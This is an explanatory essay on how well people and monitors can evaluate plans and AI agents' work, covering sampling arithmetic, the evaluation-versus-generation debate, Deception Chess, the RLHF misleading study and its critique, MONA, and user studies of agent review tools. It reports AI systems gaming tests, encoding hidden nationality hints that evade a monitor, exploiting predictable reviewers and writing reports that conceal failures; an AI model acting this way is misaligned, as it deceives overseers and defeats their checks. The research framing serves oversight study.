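The office's plan assumes that each stage either succeeds or fails. But suppose a stage can also appear to succeed while giving some records the wrong date. With three possible results per stage, a complete plan needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 decisions, and the written plan has 15 of them. If this third result has a 5 per cent chance at each stage, the office has about a one in seven chance of reaching a decision the plan doesn't cover.

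A reviewer could catch every mistake in a written plan and still miss a branch that was left out, however carefully she read. To find it, she has to ask what else could happen at each stage, which is part of making a plan. Klein's premortem might prompt her to ask this.

### Reading four paths out of sixteen

Suppose the reviewer has time to read only four of the plan's 16 outcome paths. She picks them at random and notices any fault on a path she reads. The plan has one wrong instruction. Her chance of finding it depends on k, the number of paths that pass through it:

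chance of finding the fault = 1 − C(16 − k, 4) / C(16, 4)

There are C(16, 4) = 1,820 ways to choose four paths out of 16. A last-stage decision lies on only two paths, one for each result of the last stage, so she misses the fault if all four of her paths come from the other 14. That happens in 1,001 of the 1,820 choices, so she has a 45 per cent chance of finding the fault.

| Stage with the fault | Decisions at that stage | Paths through the fault | Ways to miss it | Chance of finding it |
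|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 70 | 96% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 495 | 73% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1,001 | 45% |

More than half of the decisions are in the last stage, where faults are hardest to find. If the fault is equally likely to be at any of the 15 decisions, her overall chance of finding it is 63 per cent.

She can improve on this without reading more. If she picks one path for each combination of results in the first two stages, her four paths cover every decision in the first three stages and half of those in the last, which raises her overall chance to 73 per cent. Eight well-chosen paths cover all 15 decisions.

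The assumptions are generous, though. Her chance of finding a last-stage fault falls from 45 to 24 per cent if she has only an even chance of noticing it each time she reads a path that contains it. If the plan has two last-stage faults, she finds both only 17 per cent of the time, even if she notices every fault on the paths she reads. In a twelve-stage plan, which has 4,096 paths, reading four at random would give her a 0.2 per cent chance of finding a last-stage fault.

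### Knowing where to look

An expert would choose which paths to read rather than pick them at random. Suppose the manager believes that last-stage faults usually follow a failed export, so she reads four of the eight paths that begin with one. Her chance of finding the fault rises from 45 to 79 per cent if she is right, but falls to zero if she is wrong.

Her knowledge therefore beats random reading only if she is right more than 57 per cent of the time. A guess would be right half the time, because half of the last-stage decisions follow a failed export. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, she finds the fault 71 per cent of the time. If the new plan is so different from her earlier moves that she is right only 40 per cent of the time, she finds it 31 per cent of the time and would do better to read at random.

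She could also read the most likely paths. If each stage has a 90 per cent chance of success, four paths cover every situation with at most one failure in the first three stages. This gives a 97 per cent chance that the office will need only instructions she has read. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the other 3 per cent includes the worst combinations of failures.

Both methods are predictable, so a proposer could learn from the reviewer's decisions where she doesn't look. An AI system trained to win her approval could come to propose plans with faults in those places, because those are the faulty plans she approves. If she reads at random instead, she finds a last-stage fault 45 per cent of the time, wherever it is.

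### The case for relying on evaluation

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that in most fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it. He was defending a plan to have AI systems do much of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People would then judge this research instead of doing it.

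Many of his examples come from everyday life. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers can judge an employee's work in much less time than the work takes. He also mentions exceptions. For example, you can write your own signature more easily than someone else can tell whether a signature is yours.

Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 per cent of the time.

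The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5 per cent of them (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviewers evidently share some judgement, but two committees can also agree because both missed the same error. A conference can accept some flawed papers without serious harm, but one flawed instruction may be enough to lose the office's records.

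Leike adds two cautions that both apply to plans. Work designed to fool the reviewer may be much harder to evaluate, and evaluation may lose much of its advantage if the reviewer can't try things out. For example, a reviewer who suspects that a program contains hidden malicious code can't safely run it, and might find it easier to rewrite the program herself. The office manager can test the export on a copy of a hundred records, but she can't test the plan's long-term results this way.

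### The case against

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, traces much of his disagreement with his colleague Paul Christiano to this issue. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he describes Christiano as believing that solutions are generally easy to verify. If that were true, people could delegate almost any problem. Wentworth doubts it. He expects that many of the ordinary goods in his house have flaws he never noticed when he bought them.

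Unnoticed flaws show that checking is hard, but they don't show that making is easier. Making would be easier only if designing a better refrigerator took less work than finding out what is wrong with the existing one. Leike and Wentworth could both be right, because a reviewer may find it far easier to check a plan than to write one and still miss a fault that matters.

Checking is sometimes harder than making. It's easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A reviewer could accept only programs that she can easily see will stop. Similarly, the office manager could reject any plan she can't follow and ask for a simpler one. This protects her from plans that are hard to check, but she loses the good ones among them.

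In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI system smarter than people will consider options they don't think of and use facts they don't know. He adds that people can't work out all the consequences of its plans by inspecting them, because the plans take effect in the real world, which nobody fully understands. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

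His conclusion is about plans powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He thinks people could not check any such plan before acting on it. The argument is much weaker for a plan to move an office's records, since the manager knows most of the relevant facts and the system may not need any new ones.

The air conditioner example also suggests where Yudkowsky and Leike differ. The person from the thirteenth century couldn't predict the cold air from the design but could feel it by switching on a working machine. If people can try a plan safely on a small scale, they don't need to foresee everything. Yudkowsky worries most about plans whose first real trial could be fatal, and Leike's caution about untested code implies that he also thinks evaluation is harder in such cases.

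Most plans have parts that are easier to check than others. Joe Carlsmith emphasizes the same point about alignment research in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. In the office's plan, anyone can count the exported records, but judging whether the staff will cope if two stages fail takes experience.

### Chess with lying advisers

Members of the online forum LessWrong tried to test whether a weak chess player can use advice from stronger players when some of them are lying. *Deception Chess* (2023) describes the first game. The player, rated roughly 800 to 900, faced a computer that the organizer rated at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers rated up to about 1500 or 1600 discussed each move with him. One was honest, and the other two secretly wanted him to lose.

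The player won. He concentrated on judging the moves and paid less attention to who had suggested them. He recognized many good moves that he would not have thought of himself, and he found judging moves much easier than coming up with them. This supports Leike's principle. But he judged the advisers poorly, and thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the liars was the honest one.

The win was also partly luck. When the honest adviser recommended a queen move, one of the liars invented the objection that the queen might get trapped. The objection turned out to be correct and saved the player from a possible blunder. The same liar had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray the player late, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could.

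The player also turned down a strong sacrifice that the honest adviser suggested, because it looked suspicious. A reviewer who expects to be deceived may likewise reject the unusual steps that make a plan good.

In the second game, the player was new to chess, the advisers were rated around 1900, and he lost. With time running out, he followed a liar's advice to take a rook, although the honest adviser called the move a terrible blunder, and he lost his queen. The advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two with him, so they argued about general principles, and the honest one found it hard to show that his advice was better. The larger gap in skill probably contributed, but the player was also confused about how to read the moves and worried about the clock.

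The organizer never arranged a third game. With two games and two players, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from skill, time or chance.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger experiment. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI systems, people rate a system's answers and developers train the system to give answers that would get high ratings. If raters overlook certain mistakes, the system could learn to make them.

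Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. Another ten, all students with programming experience, judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each program. The judges saw work from AI models before and after RLHF but did not know which was which. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work.

| Task | Wrong work accepted before RLHF | Wrong work accepted after RLHF |
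|---|---|---|
| Questions, with training on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with training on general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks themselves. In the first row's version of the task, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

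The judges in the programming study were like the reviewer who always reads the same paths. They tended to test programs with a few simple inputs, and the researchers rewarded the model during training for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the model wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the judges made up. Its programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied even more on their own tests.

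Later work casts serious doubt on Wen and colleagues' explanation of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, they say they don't dispute the general idea that training on human ratings gives systems an incentive to mislead people.

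The judges did accept more of the wrong answers, whatever caused the models to produce them. So the experiment still suggests that people short of time can be easy to fool, though only ten people judged the programs and that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment no longer gives good reason to think that ordinary RLHF makes models better at fooling people.

Some separate evidence is consistent with the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80 per cent, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements. It counted how often these appeared but did not show that readers came to believe something false.

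### Approving one step at a time

If people can't reliably check long plans, developers could train systems to propose only the kinds of plans that people understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, tests a method for this called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each step for the sake of all the rewards that follow:

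ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

It may therefore learn an early step that looks harmless but sets up an undesirable way to earn a high reward later. MONA replaces the later rewards with the judgement of an overseer, who can be a person or another AI system:

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer judges how useful the step seems for the future without waiting to see what happens. If the office manager trained a system this way, she would score its choice for the export before she knew whether any records had gone missing. The system would gain nothing from a clever plan for the later stages unless she could see why its first step was useful.

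In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned lower rewards during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of proper tests.

In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with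 MONA did not learn to do this.

The advantage disappeared and the hints about nationality came back when the researchers based approval on the outcome of a loan decision made by a fixed copy of the model, rather than on whether a summary looked good. Feedback on results, which Kahneman and Klein consider essential for learning good intuition, can therefore also teach a system to exploit whatever the results don't measure.

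These experiments don't show how well people could do the overseer's job, because AI models or programmed rules did it in all of them. The two experiments with language models also had only two steps each. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that branching makes a series of steps harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, but they didn't test this. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, so the programming model could still have written a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

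The method also keeps a system from learning a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo that top Go players first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. AlphaZero's detour with the bishop would probably have looked like a mistake to an overseer too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proposed MONA for much more capable systems, whose mistakes could do greater harm, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. An overseer who approves steps on foresight has to estimate where they lead, and her estimate is least reliable when the plan is unfamiliar.

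## How well do people judge the plans and work of AI agents, and what helps?

By May 2026, the best AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 16 hours or more. However, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR mainly used self-contained tasks that a computer can score. When it added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, it found agents weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

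People still have to review what agents do. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents needed no help with 46 per cent of OpenAI's own research tasks of that length, but work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. In studies where people read an agent's plan before it acted or checked its work afterwards, they often accepted whatever looked reasonable. Better displays have made reviewing easier, but so far they haven't clearly helped people catch more mistakes.

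### Approving a plan before the agent acts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who worked with agents on six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers looked at how people's involvement in each stage affected both their trust and the results.

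The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary as they carried it out. But people easily misjudged how far to trust an agent whose plan seemed plausible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that involving people in planning doesn't teach them when to trust an agent.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain this well, since most people know roughly how to book a flight. A plausible plan may contain nothing that would alert a reviewer to a problem. A plan to find flights, pick the cheapest, enter the passenger's details and pay sounds right whether or not the agent will choose the correct date. These tasks also have few branches compared with the office's plan, so the study provides little evidence about how people review a plan with separate instructions for each failure.

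Some decisions come up only once the agent is at work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that uses a web browser and lets people edit its plan before it starts. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium's website has a box for Washington State residents to tick, and the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the twelve participants noticed this assumption. The researchers think people can't foresee many of these choices when they review a plan, and that an agent would overwhelm people if it asked about every one.

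People also find out what they want during a task. Some participants added dishes to a food order after seeing the menu, and others changed the format they had asked for. One participant, seeing that the agent had found only five of six recipes, decided that five was enough. Someone who approves a plan may therefore judge the result by different standards later.

An agent may also depart from a plan that a person has approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This saves time, but a developer who does it has reviewed only the plan, not the agent's work.

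### Checking the work afterwards

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work. In the first, twelve employees of a large technology company gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once. They all knew about AI agents but had never used this one. Magentic-UI displays its plan, a description of every action and a series of screenshots. (Several of the researchers had helped to build it.)

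The tasks were to add a pizza to an online order, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and do the aquarium calculation. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. These figures measure the person and the agent together, and the researchers chose tasks that would sometimes go wrong, so the figures don't show how often people miss mistakes in general.

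One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to a section whose heading was visible on the page, so reviewers had to notice a missing step to catch the error. In the aquarium task, the agent made up an estimate of the youth price in six attempts because it couldn't find the real one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three worked out the right answer.

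The aquarium also charges different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. Combined with the two possible answers about residency, this gives six reasonable ways to do the calculation. The agent used one of them and gave a single figure.

Participants found the full record repetitive and tiring to read, especially if they had been doing something else in the meantime. For the second study, the researchers therefore made three kinds of summary by hand:

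- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- A "specification" listed what a correct answer required, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. The full record was always available as well.

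| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

(The counts follow from the published percentages. For some answers, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.)

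The specification did best but took more than two minutes longer. The comparison is rough because each kind of summary had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been the hardest.

Participants' comments on their mistakes are probably better evidence against the flowchart. Half the participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart makes it easy to see that the steps are in a sensible order, but the agent can still carry out one of them badly. Similarly, a diagram of the office's plan could help the manager find a missing instruction, but it wouldn't show her that the export had skipped a folder.

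### A clearer display and more misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new display that combined the full record with the specification. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption brought up the relevant passage and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with a plain one that had the same record and screenshots. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could check anything in a web browser.

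| | Plain display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, which they don't consider a meaningful improvement. Their published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole rise came from two right answers that people rejected when they used the plain display.

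Participants caught mistakes about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they missed one. Neither result is precise because the study had so few people. The margin of error for the time saved includes zero, and the margin for the rise in false confidence only just excludes it.

Confidence matters if reviewers use it to decide what to check again. With the plain display, people were 1.4 points less confident after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, they were about equally confident either way. These comparisons rest on only eleven missed mistakes per display, but they are a reason to test any new display for more than speed and ease of use.

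The green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere.

Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so people outside a study may well catch fewer than 13 out of 24.

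### Does approval ask too much of people?

Two papers from 2026 argue that reviewers struggle because of what the job requires. Both make arguments and report no measurements of their own.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, to approve an agent's actions properly, a person has to judge the step at each request as an expert in the task would, foresee what might go wrong, and keep track of the agent's plan, its goal and everything it has done so far. They argue that current interfaces don't help people manage this load on working memory. They add that people who receive one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

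The part about memory fits the Minesweeper results, but it can't be the whole explanation. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants could see the complete record and still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Some of them had the information they needed and drew the wrong conclusion from it, much like the bargainers who uncovered the last sum and didn't use it.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about the long-term effects of using agents. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in a 1983 paper on the "irony of automation" that people get less practice as a machine takes over more of their work, and so are less ready to step in when it fails. If agents handle the office's next twenty moves, the manager will have to judge the agents' work by what she learned from running moves herself long ago, and her successor may never have run one.

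*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) objects that people see only the path an agent chose, even though the agent can explore a tree of possible actions before it proposes one. In the office's move, an agent could in principle compare all 1,296 ends of the tree and then ask the manager to approve exporting everything at once. She would have to imagine the alternatives and their consequences herself.

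It is less clear how often agents have such a tree to show. Some search through alternatives explicitly, but He and Lim also count cases where a language model generates alternatives only implicitly. In those cases there may be no list of rejected paths to show. An agent asked for alternatives afterwards might produce some that played no part in its choice. Those could still help the reviewer, but she wouldn't learn from them what the agent had considered.

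### Notes and diagrams for memory

Reviewers who lose track of what an agent did need a record of it. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve researchers and engineers who give agents long research tasks. One person's agents typically ran for five to thirty minutes, and making sense of the output then took thirty minutes to an hour. Several of those interviewed had already made their own aids. One kept the project's goals in a file that the agent had to consult at every review, and another had the agent draw its history as a diagram with clickable decision points.

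Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a system that draws an agent's finished work as a tree. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with its reasons and the documents it produced.

Fourteen researchers each supplied two questions from their own work, and an agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each question. The average run left 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments, along with 22 options the agent had put off and six it had ruled out. Each researcher spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and 20 minutes reviewing the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a document viewer.

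Participants rated how well they understood the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. Their median workload, on a standard scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary workspace. The hardest part of using the ordinary workspace was keeping their place, and one participant reported being unable to keep all the different outputs in mind. Atlas made this easier for most people, but three preferred the ordinary workspace for keeping their place, partly because Atlas was new to them.

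These are people's own ratings. Suh and colleagues point out that they didn't measure whether anyone checked the work more accurately, and Grunde-McLaughlin's results show that feeling surer doesn't always mean catching more mistakes. The participants also already had complaints about their usual tools, so they may have been more willing than most people to welcome a new one.

A reviewer can also have less to remember if she decides in stages. In Cocoa, a system for scientific research, a person and an agent write a plan together and then share the work. The office manager could choose an action for the export, see the result and then choose one for the conversion. She would make four decisions instead of approving fifteen instructions, and each time she would know what had already gone wrong. But her first choice still depends on the later stages, so she can't put off thinking about them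 entirely.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list Cocoa and Magentic-UI among the systems in which a person and an agent together did better than the agent alone. They also report that Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting the agent's output than on anything else, which suggests that working in stages still left them a lot to check.

### Summaries in layers

An expert shortens a plan by treating several familiar steps as one. A layered summary is meant to do the same for readers who don't know the steps well. Magentic-UI, for instance, groups the agent's actions under the steps of the plan and describes each group in a few words. The user can open a group to see the separate actions.

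A summary differs from a chunk, though, because its reader has only the label. The manager can list the steps behind "move the files", but someone who reads "converted the records" in a summary has to open the group to find out what it covers. She needs a reason to open it, and a mistake inside may not change the label.

The participants in the second study seem to have felt this tension. The full Magentic-UI record came last on average when they ranked the displays by general preference, but it came first when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking. People wanted an overview with the option of looking closer, but disagreed about which overview was best. Every display came first for somebody and last for somebody else, except that nobody ranked the flowchart first for checking.

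Summaries that leave out some of the details may help people judge an agent's work, if they take the right form. The specification departed furthest from the agent's own account, and people judged most accurately with it, though one participant found its points "too discrete" to fit into a decision. People using it went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. They may have judged better partly because the summary alone did not convince them.

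### Branches that the reviewer can't see

Layers don't help when a branch is missing from the record or hard to find in it. In the Atlas study, the ordinary workspace included the agent's whole log, with every option the agent had put off or ruled out, but participants often failed to find those options. Atlas showed them on the tree, and eight of the fourteen participants then used them as ideas for what to do next. One participant noticed that the agent had tested only two of the four or five hypotheses it had proposed, and chose two of the others for follow-up experiments.

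The list of assumptions in the specification serves a similar purpose for smaller choices. A reader who sees "The family does not live in Washington State" learns that another calculation exists. Participants in the second study liked these lists, and two used them to find mistakes.

He and Lim want agents to show what would happen on each path before the person chooses. In their example, an agent planning a trip proposes a connection with a one-hour layover, and shows the traveller that it carries a 30 per cent risk of delay and that a later flight avoids the risk for $50 more. The later flight is the better choice if a delay would cost her more than about $167 (50 ÷ 0.3). She can make this comparison only if she sees both the risk and the later flight.

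He and Lim haven't tested the idea on users, and they list several ways it could fail. Looking further ahead adds uncertainty, and showing more paths can overwhelm people. If the language model that proposed the plan also predicts the results, its predictions may be invented, leave out something important or be too optimistic, so the 30 per cent could be a guess even though it looks like a measurement.

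A trial run avoids some of this because it uses the real system. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The instructions for the AI system were much more rigid, because the writers doubted it would understand what they really wanted. The researchers suggest, among other things, that an agent should first do a quick trial run from start to finish to reveal hidden constraints.

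Nobody carried out the instructions in that study, so it doesn't show that test runs improve people's judgement. Test runs can still reveal problems that an agent's prediction might miss. If the office's new system cuts off long names, a test with a hundred records may reveal it, whereas a prediction will include it only if the agent has information about the limit.

### Links to the evidence

A reviewer who knows which decision to question still has to find out what the agent did. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether other AI systems can help with this. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, asks an AI monitor to pick out the decisions in a software project that a user ought to check, and to point to the evidence for each. It has three parts:

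- In one, the researchers removed some requirements from a project's description, and the monitor has to find choices in the program that the description no longer covers.
- In another, they made 500 changes that contradict the description but still pass all the program's existing tests. One such change scores an answer as correct if it merely resembles the right one, when the description requires an exact match.
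- The last uses 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection.

The altered programs show that a project can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. In the office, a conversion that gave some records the wrong date would pass a test that only counts the records.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that sorts the record into activities, links each to its source and connects related ones, so that the monitor doesn't have to read everything in order. With this tool, eight AI models identified decisions and located evidence better in most comparisons. They were still far from reliable, and in the real sessions no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, with or without the tool.

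These scores are for AI monitors. People in the benchmark experiments only checked that the expected answers were right, so the results don't show that a human reviewer would catch more. Sun and colleagues describe five real research tasks to illustrate possible uses of the tool. The closest test with human reviewers is Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, where links and highlights saved people time but did not help them catch more wrong answers.

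### When a machine writes the summary

All these aids leave something out, and an AI system that chooses what to omit can hide a branch as easily as show it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading reasons for their actions or wrote reports that concealed failures, and a tidy summary of such a report would make the failures harder to notice.

The user studies contain milder examples. Six participants in the Atlas study kept using Atlas for about a week. One of them understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had never obtained the intended data. The tree was more accurate than the summary here, but it shows only options that the agent recorded. Similarly, a participant in the second Magentic-UI study complained that citations lead people along the agent's own path and away from other sources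 that might contradict it.

Reviewers also miss problems when they are given only the raw record. Participants overlooked dropped options in the full log and mistakes in the full Magentic-UI display. People won't finish reading a full record, but a summary may leave something out.

The objection applies more to some aids than others. Sun and colleagues' tool sorts the record by fixed rules, without a language model, so no AI system decides what goes into it. An AI monitor still chooses what to point out to the user, but she can follow each link back to the source. This lets her catch a false description of something in the record, but not an omission from the record itself.

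A reviewer can depend even less on the agent by writing her own list of requirements before it starts. For the records move, she might require that the number of records match, that dates stay the same and that a backup exist before the switch. She will then notice if the agent's summary leaves one out. She should also look for the evidence herself, because the ticks in the Magentic-UI study reflected the agent's false claims. Her list will miss anything she hasn't thought of, so it works best alongside the agent's list of assumptions.

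### Experts and novices as reviewers

Expertise should help a reviewer choose what to put on that list, but these studies offer little evidence that it does. Neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues compared subject experts with novices. The people who checked Magentic-UI had experience with AI agents, but the tasks were about pizzas, recipes and ticket prices. The Atlas participants knew their subjects, since they reviewed work on their own research questions, but no novices reviewed the same work, and the study didn't measure whether the experts found its mistakes.

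One participant in the second Magentic-UI study saw a reason to check again if the agent took a different path from the one they would have taken. This test would catch an agent that had gone off course, but it would also flag a good plan that nobody had thought of, like the ones the grandmasters studied, and it would miss a mistake inside a familiar step. Several other participants accepted wrong answers because the agent had gone about the task much as they would have.

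Mitchell and colleagues argue that experts also rely too much on AI systems, especially just outside their own field. Their example is an experienced developer using an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. This would fit the results for chess players outside their own openings, but an example doesn't show how much more experts miss outside their field, or whether they still catch more than beginners.
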